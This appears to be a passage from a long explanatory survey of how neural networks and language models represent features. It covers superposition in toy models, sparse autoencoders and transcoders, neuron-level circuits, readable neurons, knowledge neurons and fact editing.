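With ReLU, the opposed pair works well. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(0.8) = 0.8$ and $\text{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$, both correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are present. Values of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give $h = 0.3$ and outputs of 0.3 and 0.

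If each feature is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, the average squared error of the opposed pair (with $b = 0$) is $p^2/3$. A network that ignores the second feature and always outputs its average value has an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$.

| How often each feature is present | Ignore one feature | Opposed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| One time in ten | 0.031 | 0.003 |

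The two errors are equal at $p = 4/7$, so the opposed pair is better when the features are present less than about 57% of the time. The better arrangement changes abruptly there, which is why the paper compares the onset of superposition to a phase change. In a larger toy model, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition begins when $1/(1-S)$ reaches about 1.7, so each feature is present about 59% of the time. Arrangements more crowded than opposed pairs appear when features are present about a quarter of the time.

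The same progression occurs with five features of unequal importance and two hidden units. When the features are always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four of them, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Although the features are now sparse, a single feature usually activates both units, so the code is not sparse in its units.

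Whether features share a dimension depends on whether they occur together. In the experiments, features that always appeared together tended to get directions at right angles, while those that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions. This fits the fact that an opposed pair fails only when both features are present. Thorpe's semi-distributed code uses the same principle, in which colours share units with each other because an object has only one colour.

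A network can also have superposition and still leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes this case from one where every feature is represented, using an effective number of represented features, a participation ratio calculated from the lengths of the vectors $W_i$. If this number lies between the number of units and the total number of features, some directions must overlap and some features are missing. If it equals the total number of features, the network represents them all.

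### How much of a dimension each feature has

*Toy Models of Superposition* also measures how much of a dimension a single feature has to itself. Let $u_i = W_i/|W_i|$ be the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of feature $i$. The feature's dimensionality is then

$$D_i = \frac{|W_i|^2}{\sum_j (u_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature $i$. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including $i$ itself, extends along the direction of feature $i$.

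For an opposed pair with vectors of length 1, the denominator is $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2. In a pentagon, two of the other directions are 72 degrees away and two are 144 degrees away, so

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2\cos^2 72^\circ + 2\cos^2 144^\circ} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.19 + 1.31} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
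|---|---|---|---|
| A dimension of its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In each row of the table, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the dimensionalities of individual features clustered at the table's fractions below 1, and at 0 for features the network had not learned. The paper warns that such regular geometry may be partly specific to the toy model. Making one feature more or less common than the others distorted the pentagon, and making it about 2.5 times rarer replaced the pentagon with two pairs of opposed features that left the rare feature out.

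Feature dimensionality doesn't measure how many units a feature involves. A rotation $Q$ turns every $W_i$ into $QW_i$ and leaves all the dot products unchanged, so every $D_i$ stays the same. Four codes in a layer of two units illustrate this:

| Code | Units per feature | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, each with its own unit | 1 | 1 |
| The same code, rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 1 |
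| Four features, one opposed pair on each unit | 1 | 1/2 |
| The same code, rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 1/2 |

The measure shows how features share dimensions, while the number of units each feature involves shows how widely it is spread over the neuron basis. Features that each involve only one unit can still be in superposition, and features that involve every unit may not be. The toy networks provide little evidence about spread because they apply ReLU to their outputs and not to their hidden units, so the architecture doesn't favour directions aligned with those units.

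### From directions to counts

Calculating $D_i$ requires knowing the features, which researchers do in a toy model but not in a language model. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them from activation vectors alone. It approximates each vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where the directions $d_i$ have length 1 and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which ReLU keeps from being negative. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$. The fixed length of the directions stops the autoencoder from evading the penalty by rescaling. The number of features that remain in use is then an estimate of how many the layer represents.

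Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They preferred a simple autoencoder to more powerful algorithms, which might find features that the model itself cannot access.

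One of the 4,096 features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction had components of at least 0.1 in size on 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Such languages rarely appear together, so they are natural candidates for sharing units. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

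A human rater gave the median neuron a score of 0 out of 14, which according to Cammarata means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues argue that the typical autoencoder feature, by contrast, is interpretable. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features that don't line up with the neurons also make neurons polysemantic, so the low ratings are only weak evidence of superposition.

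Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, yet the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To explain why, they consider four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word, and a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for the first context, the model can predict that word perfectly but must split its probability equally among the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 = 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the contexts, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is only $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so training to predict the next word favours the polysemantic neuron.

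### Effective features per neuron

A plain count of dictionary features gives a feature that is almost never active the same weight as a very common one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the autoencoder's total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features $F$ and the amount of superposition $\psi$ in a layer of $N$ neurons are

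$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If their shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, then $F = 3.3$, and in a layer of two neurons $\psi = 3.3/2 = 1.65$. Bereska and colleagues treat any value of $\psi$ above 1 as superposition.

Bereska and colleagues checked a measure of the effective number of features on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Values obtained through autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. In small networks trained on logical tasks, dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout would increase the spread of each feature while reducing superposition.

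They also compressed transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. The ratio rose to 1 and then stopped, and further compression made the models fail. These tasks probably need most of their features on every input, so the features are too dense for superposition to work.

In the language model Pythia-70M, the ratio was highest in an early MLP layer, where 21,000 autoencoder features were active at some point. The paper gives two effective numbers of features for this layer, 5,600 and 10,000, and describes it as having 20 times as many features as neurons. That factor matches 10,000 divided by 512, the number of coordinates in the layer's output. But the layer has 2,048 hidden neurons, so it would have about 3 or 5 features per neuron, depending on which effective number is used.

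Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. That interpretation is doubtful if some features are rare. Their example is a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones. If its layer had 100 neurons, $\psi$ would be 0.5, which counts as no superposition, yet 1,000 directions can't all be at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions. The measure works better as an effective number of commonly used features than as a test for overlap.

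The measure has been used to test a suspected link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. In toy models, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* found a correlation of about 0.99 between this vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. If superposition caused the vulnerability in general, training a network to resist attacks should reduce its number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues found that such training reduced the number by up to 60% in image tasks with ten classes, but sometimes doubled it when there were only two classes.

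### What the counts depend on

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so finding 4,096 features in a dictionary of 4,096 doesn't show that the layer represents that many. A larger dictionary may divide one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary had a main Arabic feature, another that responded to the Arabic prefix *al-*, and another that responded to the first part of characters split across two tokens. Whether the model has one feature for Arabic script or several depends on how finely the autoencoder divides the model's activity.

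Arora and colleagues checked whether their chosen size was reasonable by repeating their search from different random starting points and merging the directions that nearly coincided. The merged set was about as large as each original set, which suggests that the searches found the same 2,000 directions. But they note that dictionaries list far more than 2,000 word senses, so these directions are broad topics rather than individual meanings.

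Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from half to 16 times the number of neurons in a network with 64 hidden neurons. With a weak penalty on activation, the effective number of features kept growing with the dictionary. With a strong enough penalty it levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. The count therefore need not depend on dictionary size, but it still depends on the penalty, which the researcher also chooses. For this reason, Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of relying on absolute counts.

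A second objection is that autoencoders find interpretable features even in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For a sample of features, a language model described what activated each one, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

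Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, which a random network preserves or even amplifies. A feature that responds to a single rare word is easy to describe, even if the network didn't learn it. High average interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features learned in training.

Trained and random models did differ, however. In trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts should, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Random models also scored relatively low among small Pythia models, which agrees with the finding of Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Causal tests provide stronger evidence for individual features. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature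 to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

Autoencoders also miss part of what a layer represents. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that replacing a layer's activations with the best autoencoder reconstructions of the time made a language model perform about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part could contain more features, or structure that isn't made up of sparse directions.

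### The car and dog circuit

The idea that trained networks use superposition drew early support from InceptionV1, an image network. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature in an unused combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it.

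Cammarata now considers this a mistake, because no later neuron uses the combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He says this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. His objection supplies the right test for superposition in a real circuit, which is whether a later layer recovers each feature from the overlapping code, as the output layer demonstrably does in the toy model.

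He also reinterprets a famous polysemantic neuron in the same network. It responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he attributes to a V shape they share. He blames the network's architecture for the many uninterpretable neurons in its last layer, because ordinary improvements made 99–100% of them easy to interpret without changing the network's size or training data. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things. Under superposition theory, unrelated combinations should be more common when units are scarce.

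This evidence weakens the case from InceptionV1 but doesn't settle it. A layer with readable neurons can still represent further features through combinations of those neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders found curve detectors in the network's early layers that were not apparent from single neurons. Other critics object to Cammarata's wider conclusions about language models. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

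Superposition may also be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Another is that decomposing a model's weights yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once is consistent with her view. If she is right, an autoencoder could find more features than dimensions in the residual stream of a model whose MLP neurons mostly serve one function each.

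## How many neurons language models use for a concept, a fact or a prediction

Published counts of the neurons behind a language model's output range from two to 286,000 because they measure different things. Some studies count the neurons a model needs to predict the next token almost as well as usual. Others count the neurons that produce one behaviour, such as choosing between *is* and *are*, or the neurons that must be changed to make the model get a fact wrong. None of these counts shows whether the neurons are *readable*, meaning that a person can accurately describe what each one does. The distributed code for four animals is readable because each unit has a clear meaning (mammal, small, large or fish), even though no single unit stands for a dog, as one would in a local code.

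### A small share of a large number

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Tigges and colleagues used the loss to test how many neurons the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. This model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token, because a component called the router sends the token to a few experts in each layer. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons together. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations on every token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

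If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058, which typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6%, since $e^{-0.058} = 0.94$. The same average rise could also come from uneven damage, with 99 tokens in 100 unaffected and the correct answer on the remaining one becoming 330 times less likely.

inneratom-ai turned the experiment around, fixing the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model has to keep to stay within it. The 23 open models in the study had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they have no router and all their neurons work on every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the number of neurons a model needs is its total number times the share it needs. The largest Gemma 3 has about 36 times as many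 neurons as the smallest, and it needs 0.57 times the share, so the number it needs on each token is $36 \times 0.57 = 20.5$ times as large.

| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
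| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

As language models grow, they become sparser in the share of neurons they use, but their predictions become more distributed in the number of neurons they need. Treves–Rolls sparseness and L0 differ in the same way, because Treves–Rolls sparseness ignores copies of a code and L0 counts them. The share is useful to an engineer who wants to skip idle neurons, but the number matters more to a researcher who wants to explain a prediction, because the researcher has to interpret each neuron the model needs.

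The number of neurons may grow with model size partly because the allowed increase in loss is set as a percentage. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller increase. Under the 2.9% rule, the loss can rise by 0.10 for a model with a loss of 3.5 but by only 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2, so the second model has to reproduce its original predictions more closely.

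The strongest neurons are also not necessarily the most useful set. Ranking by activation doesn't account for how much each neuron writes to the residual stream, so a better-chosen set might be smaller. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that keeping only the strongest activations in Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers changed its predictions a lot. Training a linear map to correct what remained of each layer's output recovered much of the lost performance. This suggests that the many weak neurons matter, but mostly through their combined effect, a simple adjustment that a linear map can imitate.

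### What the router contributes

The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept is a share of the neurons in the chosen experts. Each layer also has a shared expert, which works on every token, and they left this one untouched. Once the shared expert is included, inneratom-ai calculates, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. A shared expert of 512 neurons would give this figure:

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} = 18\%.$$

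The model needs fewer neurons when all of these are ranked together than when the whole shared expert is kept. With the joint ranking, it needs 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same loss limit. This percentage would be far smaller if the total included neurons in the experts that the router did not select.

Routing can also make a neuron look more selective. Suppose a neuron would respond equally to Python code and to romance novels, but the router sends only code to the expert that contains it. A researcher who records the neuron will see it respond only to code, because the novels never reach it.

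inneratom-ai tested how much this matters in two mixture-of-experts models. In these models, the strongest activations of expert neurons fall on few distinct tokens, as long as the measurement covers only the tokens that the router sends them. When an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their selectivity therefore came from the sorting and not from the neurons. The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it.

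### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues reported a much smaller number in January 2026. They found that a circuit of about 100 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons (about 0.02%) was enough to control whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject.

A researcher can't remove half a million neurons one at a time, so such studies estimate the effect of removing each one. Shilov and colleagues use the score

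$$\text{score}_k = \left|\,a_k\,\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial a_k}\right|,$$

where $a_k$ is the neuron's activation and $p$ is the probability of the token the model considers most likely. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6, so switching the neuron off should multiply the probability by about $e^{-0.6} = 0.55$. One run of the model forwards and one backwards gives the score for every neuron. The estimate assumes that the effect is a straight line, which fails when neurons duplicate one another. If either of two neurons is enough, a small change to one of them makes no difference, and both can score close to zero.

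Arora and colleagues used a refined version of this score. Their neuron circuits were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features and just as faithful, meaning that they reproduced the model's behaviour equally well. They also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the step from the city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

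Verb agreement can take a hundred neurons while a prediction takes hundreds of thousands, because agreement is only a small part of predicting a word. The test for agreement compares the probabilities of two forms of the same verb, such as *is* and *are*. Neurons that signal that a verb comes next, or that the text is about keys, raise both probabilities about equally. Their effects cancel out in the comparison, so the count includes only neurons that raise the probability of one form more than the other.

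### Searching for groups without choosing the behaviour

Verb agreement is an obvious candidate for a compact circuit, and researchers chose it in advance. Shilov and colleagues instead grouped neurons by the model's activity. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and kept the top five in each layer for each prompt. They then connected pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than chance would predict, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into tightly connected communities.

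They then tested each community on new prompts. Removing the community had to change the model's prediction substantially, and so did removing all the MLP neurons in the same layers. (A few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts stayed on throughout.) Finally, keeping only the community in those layers had to leave the prediction almost intact. Thousands of communities passed on at least some prompts, including these:

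| Behaviour | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Make the word *fraction* less likely | 2 | 1 |
| Copy a name from earlier in the text | 7 | 4 |
| Add numbers | 8 | 2 |
| Choose *is* or *are* after *there* | 9 | 9 |
| Close a bracket | 32 | 8 |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | 4 |

Only a minority of new prompts had a community that passed all the tests. With at most 128 neurons per community, 10.3% of prompts had one that passed for at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly assembled groups, and 3.3% had one that passed for 12 or more layers together. With at most 16 neurons, 6.7% had one that passed for at least one layer.

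Even a community that passes explains only what certain layers contribute to the prediction, because the other layers still work normally with all their neurons. Many communities also have narrow functions. A language model sorted them by behaviour and put 42% under common phrases, such as *make up*, and only 4% under retrieval and computation.

The other 90% of prompts may depend on wider groups of neurons, but the search could also have missed compact groups. It covered only the last token of each prompt, so it could not find a group that reads a number at one position and adds it at another. It also allowed each neuron to belong to only one community at a time. If a neuron helps with several behaviours, as a unit in a distributed code should, this splits up groups that belong together.

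### Different neurons for different examples

Adding 17 and 25 may use different neurons from adding 31 and 46, even though a person would call both of them addition. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often this happens. They took six tasks, among them addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, and five models with between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest scores as the circuit $C_i$ for that example. They then formed the set $S$ of neurons that appear in at least half of these circuits, and calculated

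$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The median reuse was only about 4%. A 10% circuit contains roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so about 900 to 1,400 of them recur in at least half of the examples. When Li and Subramani raised that threshold to 85% of the examples, almost no neurons met it.

The fixed size of the circuits may explain part of the low reuse of neurons. If only 1,000 neurons matter for addition, the other 29,000 in a 30,000-neuron circuit hardly matter and will vary from one example to the next. But Li and Subramani found much lower reuse for neurons than for larger components at every circuit size they tried, down to 1% of the neurons. The circuits also depend on the scoring method. Two standard methods produced neuron circuits for the same task that shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

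In most tasks, removing the neurons that did recur did more damage than removing the same number of random neurons. It also damaged the task far more than removing another task's recurring neurons did. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks were much less specific to a task. One method found a median reuse of 89% for these components, but removing one task's components harmed another task almost as much as removing that task's own. A model thus uses different neurons for different tasks but the same blocks for nearly every task. Hinton and colleagues also described distributed codes as differing by scale, but in the opposite way, as local at a large scale and distributed at a small one.

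### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

SAEs were meant to find features that single neurons do not show. If many learned features match single neurons anyway, that is evidence that the neurons already form a good basis for describing the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such matches in transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder is trained to compute an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Each feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. They called a feature a *neuron feature* if both directions had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

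In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features ranged from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Early layers had almost no neuron features. Whether a model's concepts line up with its neurons therefore depends on the layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic.

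They also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer from different random starting points, reasoning that a real feature should appear in both. With dictionaries of about 32,000 features, 9,800 features recurred, and 7,600 of these matched a single neuron. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of these matched a single neuron. Most features therefore did not recur, and single neurons explain a large part of those that did. The other 11,500 or so recurring features in the largest dictionaries are what we would expect if some concepts had their own pattern over several neurons.

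One case suggests that language models can represent a concept with a combination of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for *red*, three polysemantic neurons in one layer become active, and none of them is a neuron for red. A transcoder had features for red that combined two to four neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied a larger sample of 1,500 two-word phrases, choosing the neuron or transcoder feature that best indicated each one. The neurons scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification. But the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, whereas it did for 76% of the transcoder features. A neuron can therefore help detect a phrase reliably in a test without responding most strongly to it. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, about 20% of phrases did have a matching neuron.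 Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original models represent the phrases as features or whether the transcoder introduced them.

### How researchers judged that a neuron has one job

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can have a separate role for each sign. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles. He estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

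The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata counts a job and what he calls its offshoots as one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and later *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*. He calls this spread to related things recursive generalisation. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might count two jobs.

It also depends on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things. From strong activations in the small samples he has studied closely, he judges that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. This is a looser standard, which a neuron with several related jobs can also meet. He warns against treating the 90% figure as precise. His tools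 can also make a neuron's jobs seem less related than they are. One tool used only the preceding text, so it recorded unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the word *boat* came next.

These choices make the claim hard to test, because a researcher who looks long enough for a connection between two things will often find one. Tigges and colleagues use a stricter procedure, in which they trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group the times it is active by these connections. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all their causal effect.

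Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of neurons could be used to predict their behavior. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. They then switched the neuron off and put the predicted activations in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions also helped in writing text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

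The 95% is weaker evidence if the neuron is rarely active. If one passage in 1,000 activates it, an error rate of 5% means about 50 false detections for each correct one. The 73% is better evidence, but it applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, since neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder over their whole range.

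Three researchers outside Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, objected to his conclusions. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Potts said that the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier, and Hilton wrote that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. The three mostly dispute how much follows from readable neurons, not whether the neurons are readable. Cammarata said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

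A neuron with only one function can still be one of 200 neurons with that function, or one of 286,000 that a model needs to predict a word. The 90% figure therefore describes whether concepts share neurons, but doesn't show how many neurons each concept is spread across.

The findings may also depend on the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that people wanted interpretability so that they could anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. Descriptions that fit neurons on ordinary text may fail on unusual text. Plaut and McClelland raised a similar objection to grandmother cells, that nobody can test a neuron on everything.

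### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what their fixed output vectors contribute to the model's output, instead of by the text that activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but in both cases it contributes *John* to the output, because the tool is called John the Ripper. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

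In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because it is a share of cases rather than of neurons and concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion. The John neuron does not count toward the 1%, however many unrelated texts activate it. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, so a label for a neuron's output is useful beyond its own layer.

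The John neuron is easy to interpret, but it isn't a local representation of either fact. Switching it off to make the model forget the tool would probably also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

### Knowledge neurons and edited facts

Researchers were looking for where a model stores a fact before these tools existed. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues looked for what they called "knowledge neurons" in BERT by giving it sentences with a missing word, such as the name of a country's capital. They raised each neuron's activation gradually from zero to its actual value and added up the effect on the probability of the correct word. They kept only the neurons whose total effect was large for many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

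Setting the four neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only about 29% on average, for example from 0.60 to 0.43. The neurons helped the model recall the fact, but most of its ability to do so depended on other parts of the network. The fact was therefore not stored in a local code with a few copies, as the small number of neurons might suggest.

Kevin Meng and colleagues used a different method in the same year. They added noise to the name of the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most effective places included MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these layers store facts, and they showed that changing the weights of just one layer could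 make a model answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

One layer is a narrow location, but the edit is spread over the layer's neurons. Suppose the subject gives the neurons activations $a_k$, and the layer's output has to change by a vector $\Delta$. A simplified version of the method changes each neuron's output vector $v_k$ by

$$\Delta v_k = \frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\Delta.$$

With activations of (2, 1, 1, 0), the four output vectors change by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0 of $\Delta$. Each change is multiplied by its neuron's activation, so the output changes by $(\tfrac23 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac16)\Delta = \Delta$. As in the rose-and-steak memory, which uses the same arithmetic, the edit can also affect other subjects. One with activations of (0, 1, 0, 2) would have its output changed by 1/6 of $\Delta$. The full method reduces this interference by accounting for which neurons are usually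 active together. In 2023, Meng and colleagues extended it to thousands of facts at once and divided each change among several layers.

A successful edit is not good evidence of where a model stored the original fact. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layers where restoring activations best recovered a fact did not predict which layers were best for editing it. An edit can work in any part of the model that can influence the answer, even if it only overrides a fact that remains elsewhere. Li and Subramani name model editing among the applications that assume a model has separable parts for separate purposes, and their own results call that assumption into question.

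### Several routes to one answer

In a series of posts on how models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain neuron by neuron how early MLP layers look up an athlete's sport from their name. This is difficult because many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model has to respond to the combination. Despite considerable effort, the team did not find a simple account of the lookup in terms of single neurons. One neuron pushed the model's answer towards baseball and away from football, so it contributed to the answer for athletes in more than one sport.

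Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found in 2024 that models recall a fact by adding up several independent contributions. When a model is asked which country the Colosseum is in, some parts of it respond to the Colosseum and promote related words, such as Rome and Italy, while others respond to the request for a country and promote countries in general. Italy is the only word that all of them promote, so no single contribution needs to identify the answer.

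A small example shows the effect. Let one route promote Italy and ten other things connected with the Colosseum, and let a second route promote Italy and ten other countries. Each route adds 4 to the score of every word it promotes. A model converts scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Ignoring all other words, the probability of Italy is

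$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 20\,e^4} = 0.73.$$

If the model has only one of the routes, it gives Italy the same score as ten other words, and Italy's probability falls to 0.09. The model needs both routes, and neither contains the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy.

Now suppose 40 neurons make up the Colosseum route, each adding 0.1 to the score of every word the route promotes. Removing one lowers the probability of Italy only from 0.73 to 0.72. Italy remains the most likely word until the last of the 40 is gone, because its score is always slightly higher than those of the other countries. A researcher who removes single neurons will conclude that none matters, although each helps and has the same clear meaning.

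This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that disrupting a real model's recall of a fact usually takes changes to many neurons, which are generally related to the fact. The model recalled facts through several paths, which the researchers could interpret. A list of the neurons behind a fact may therefore be long but still make sense to a reader, for example if it contains neurons for Rome, ancient buildings and European countries.

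In their second article, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Blocking a few routes to an answer can make a model fail a test even if many of the neurons that represent the related concepts remain intact.
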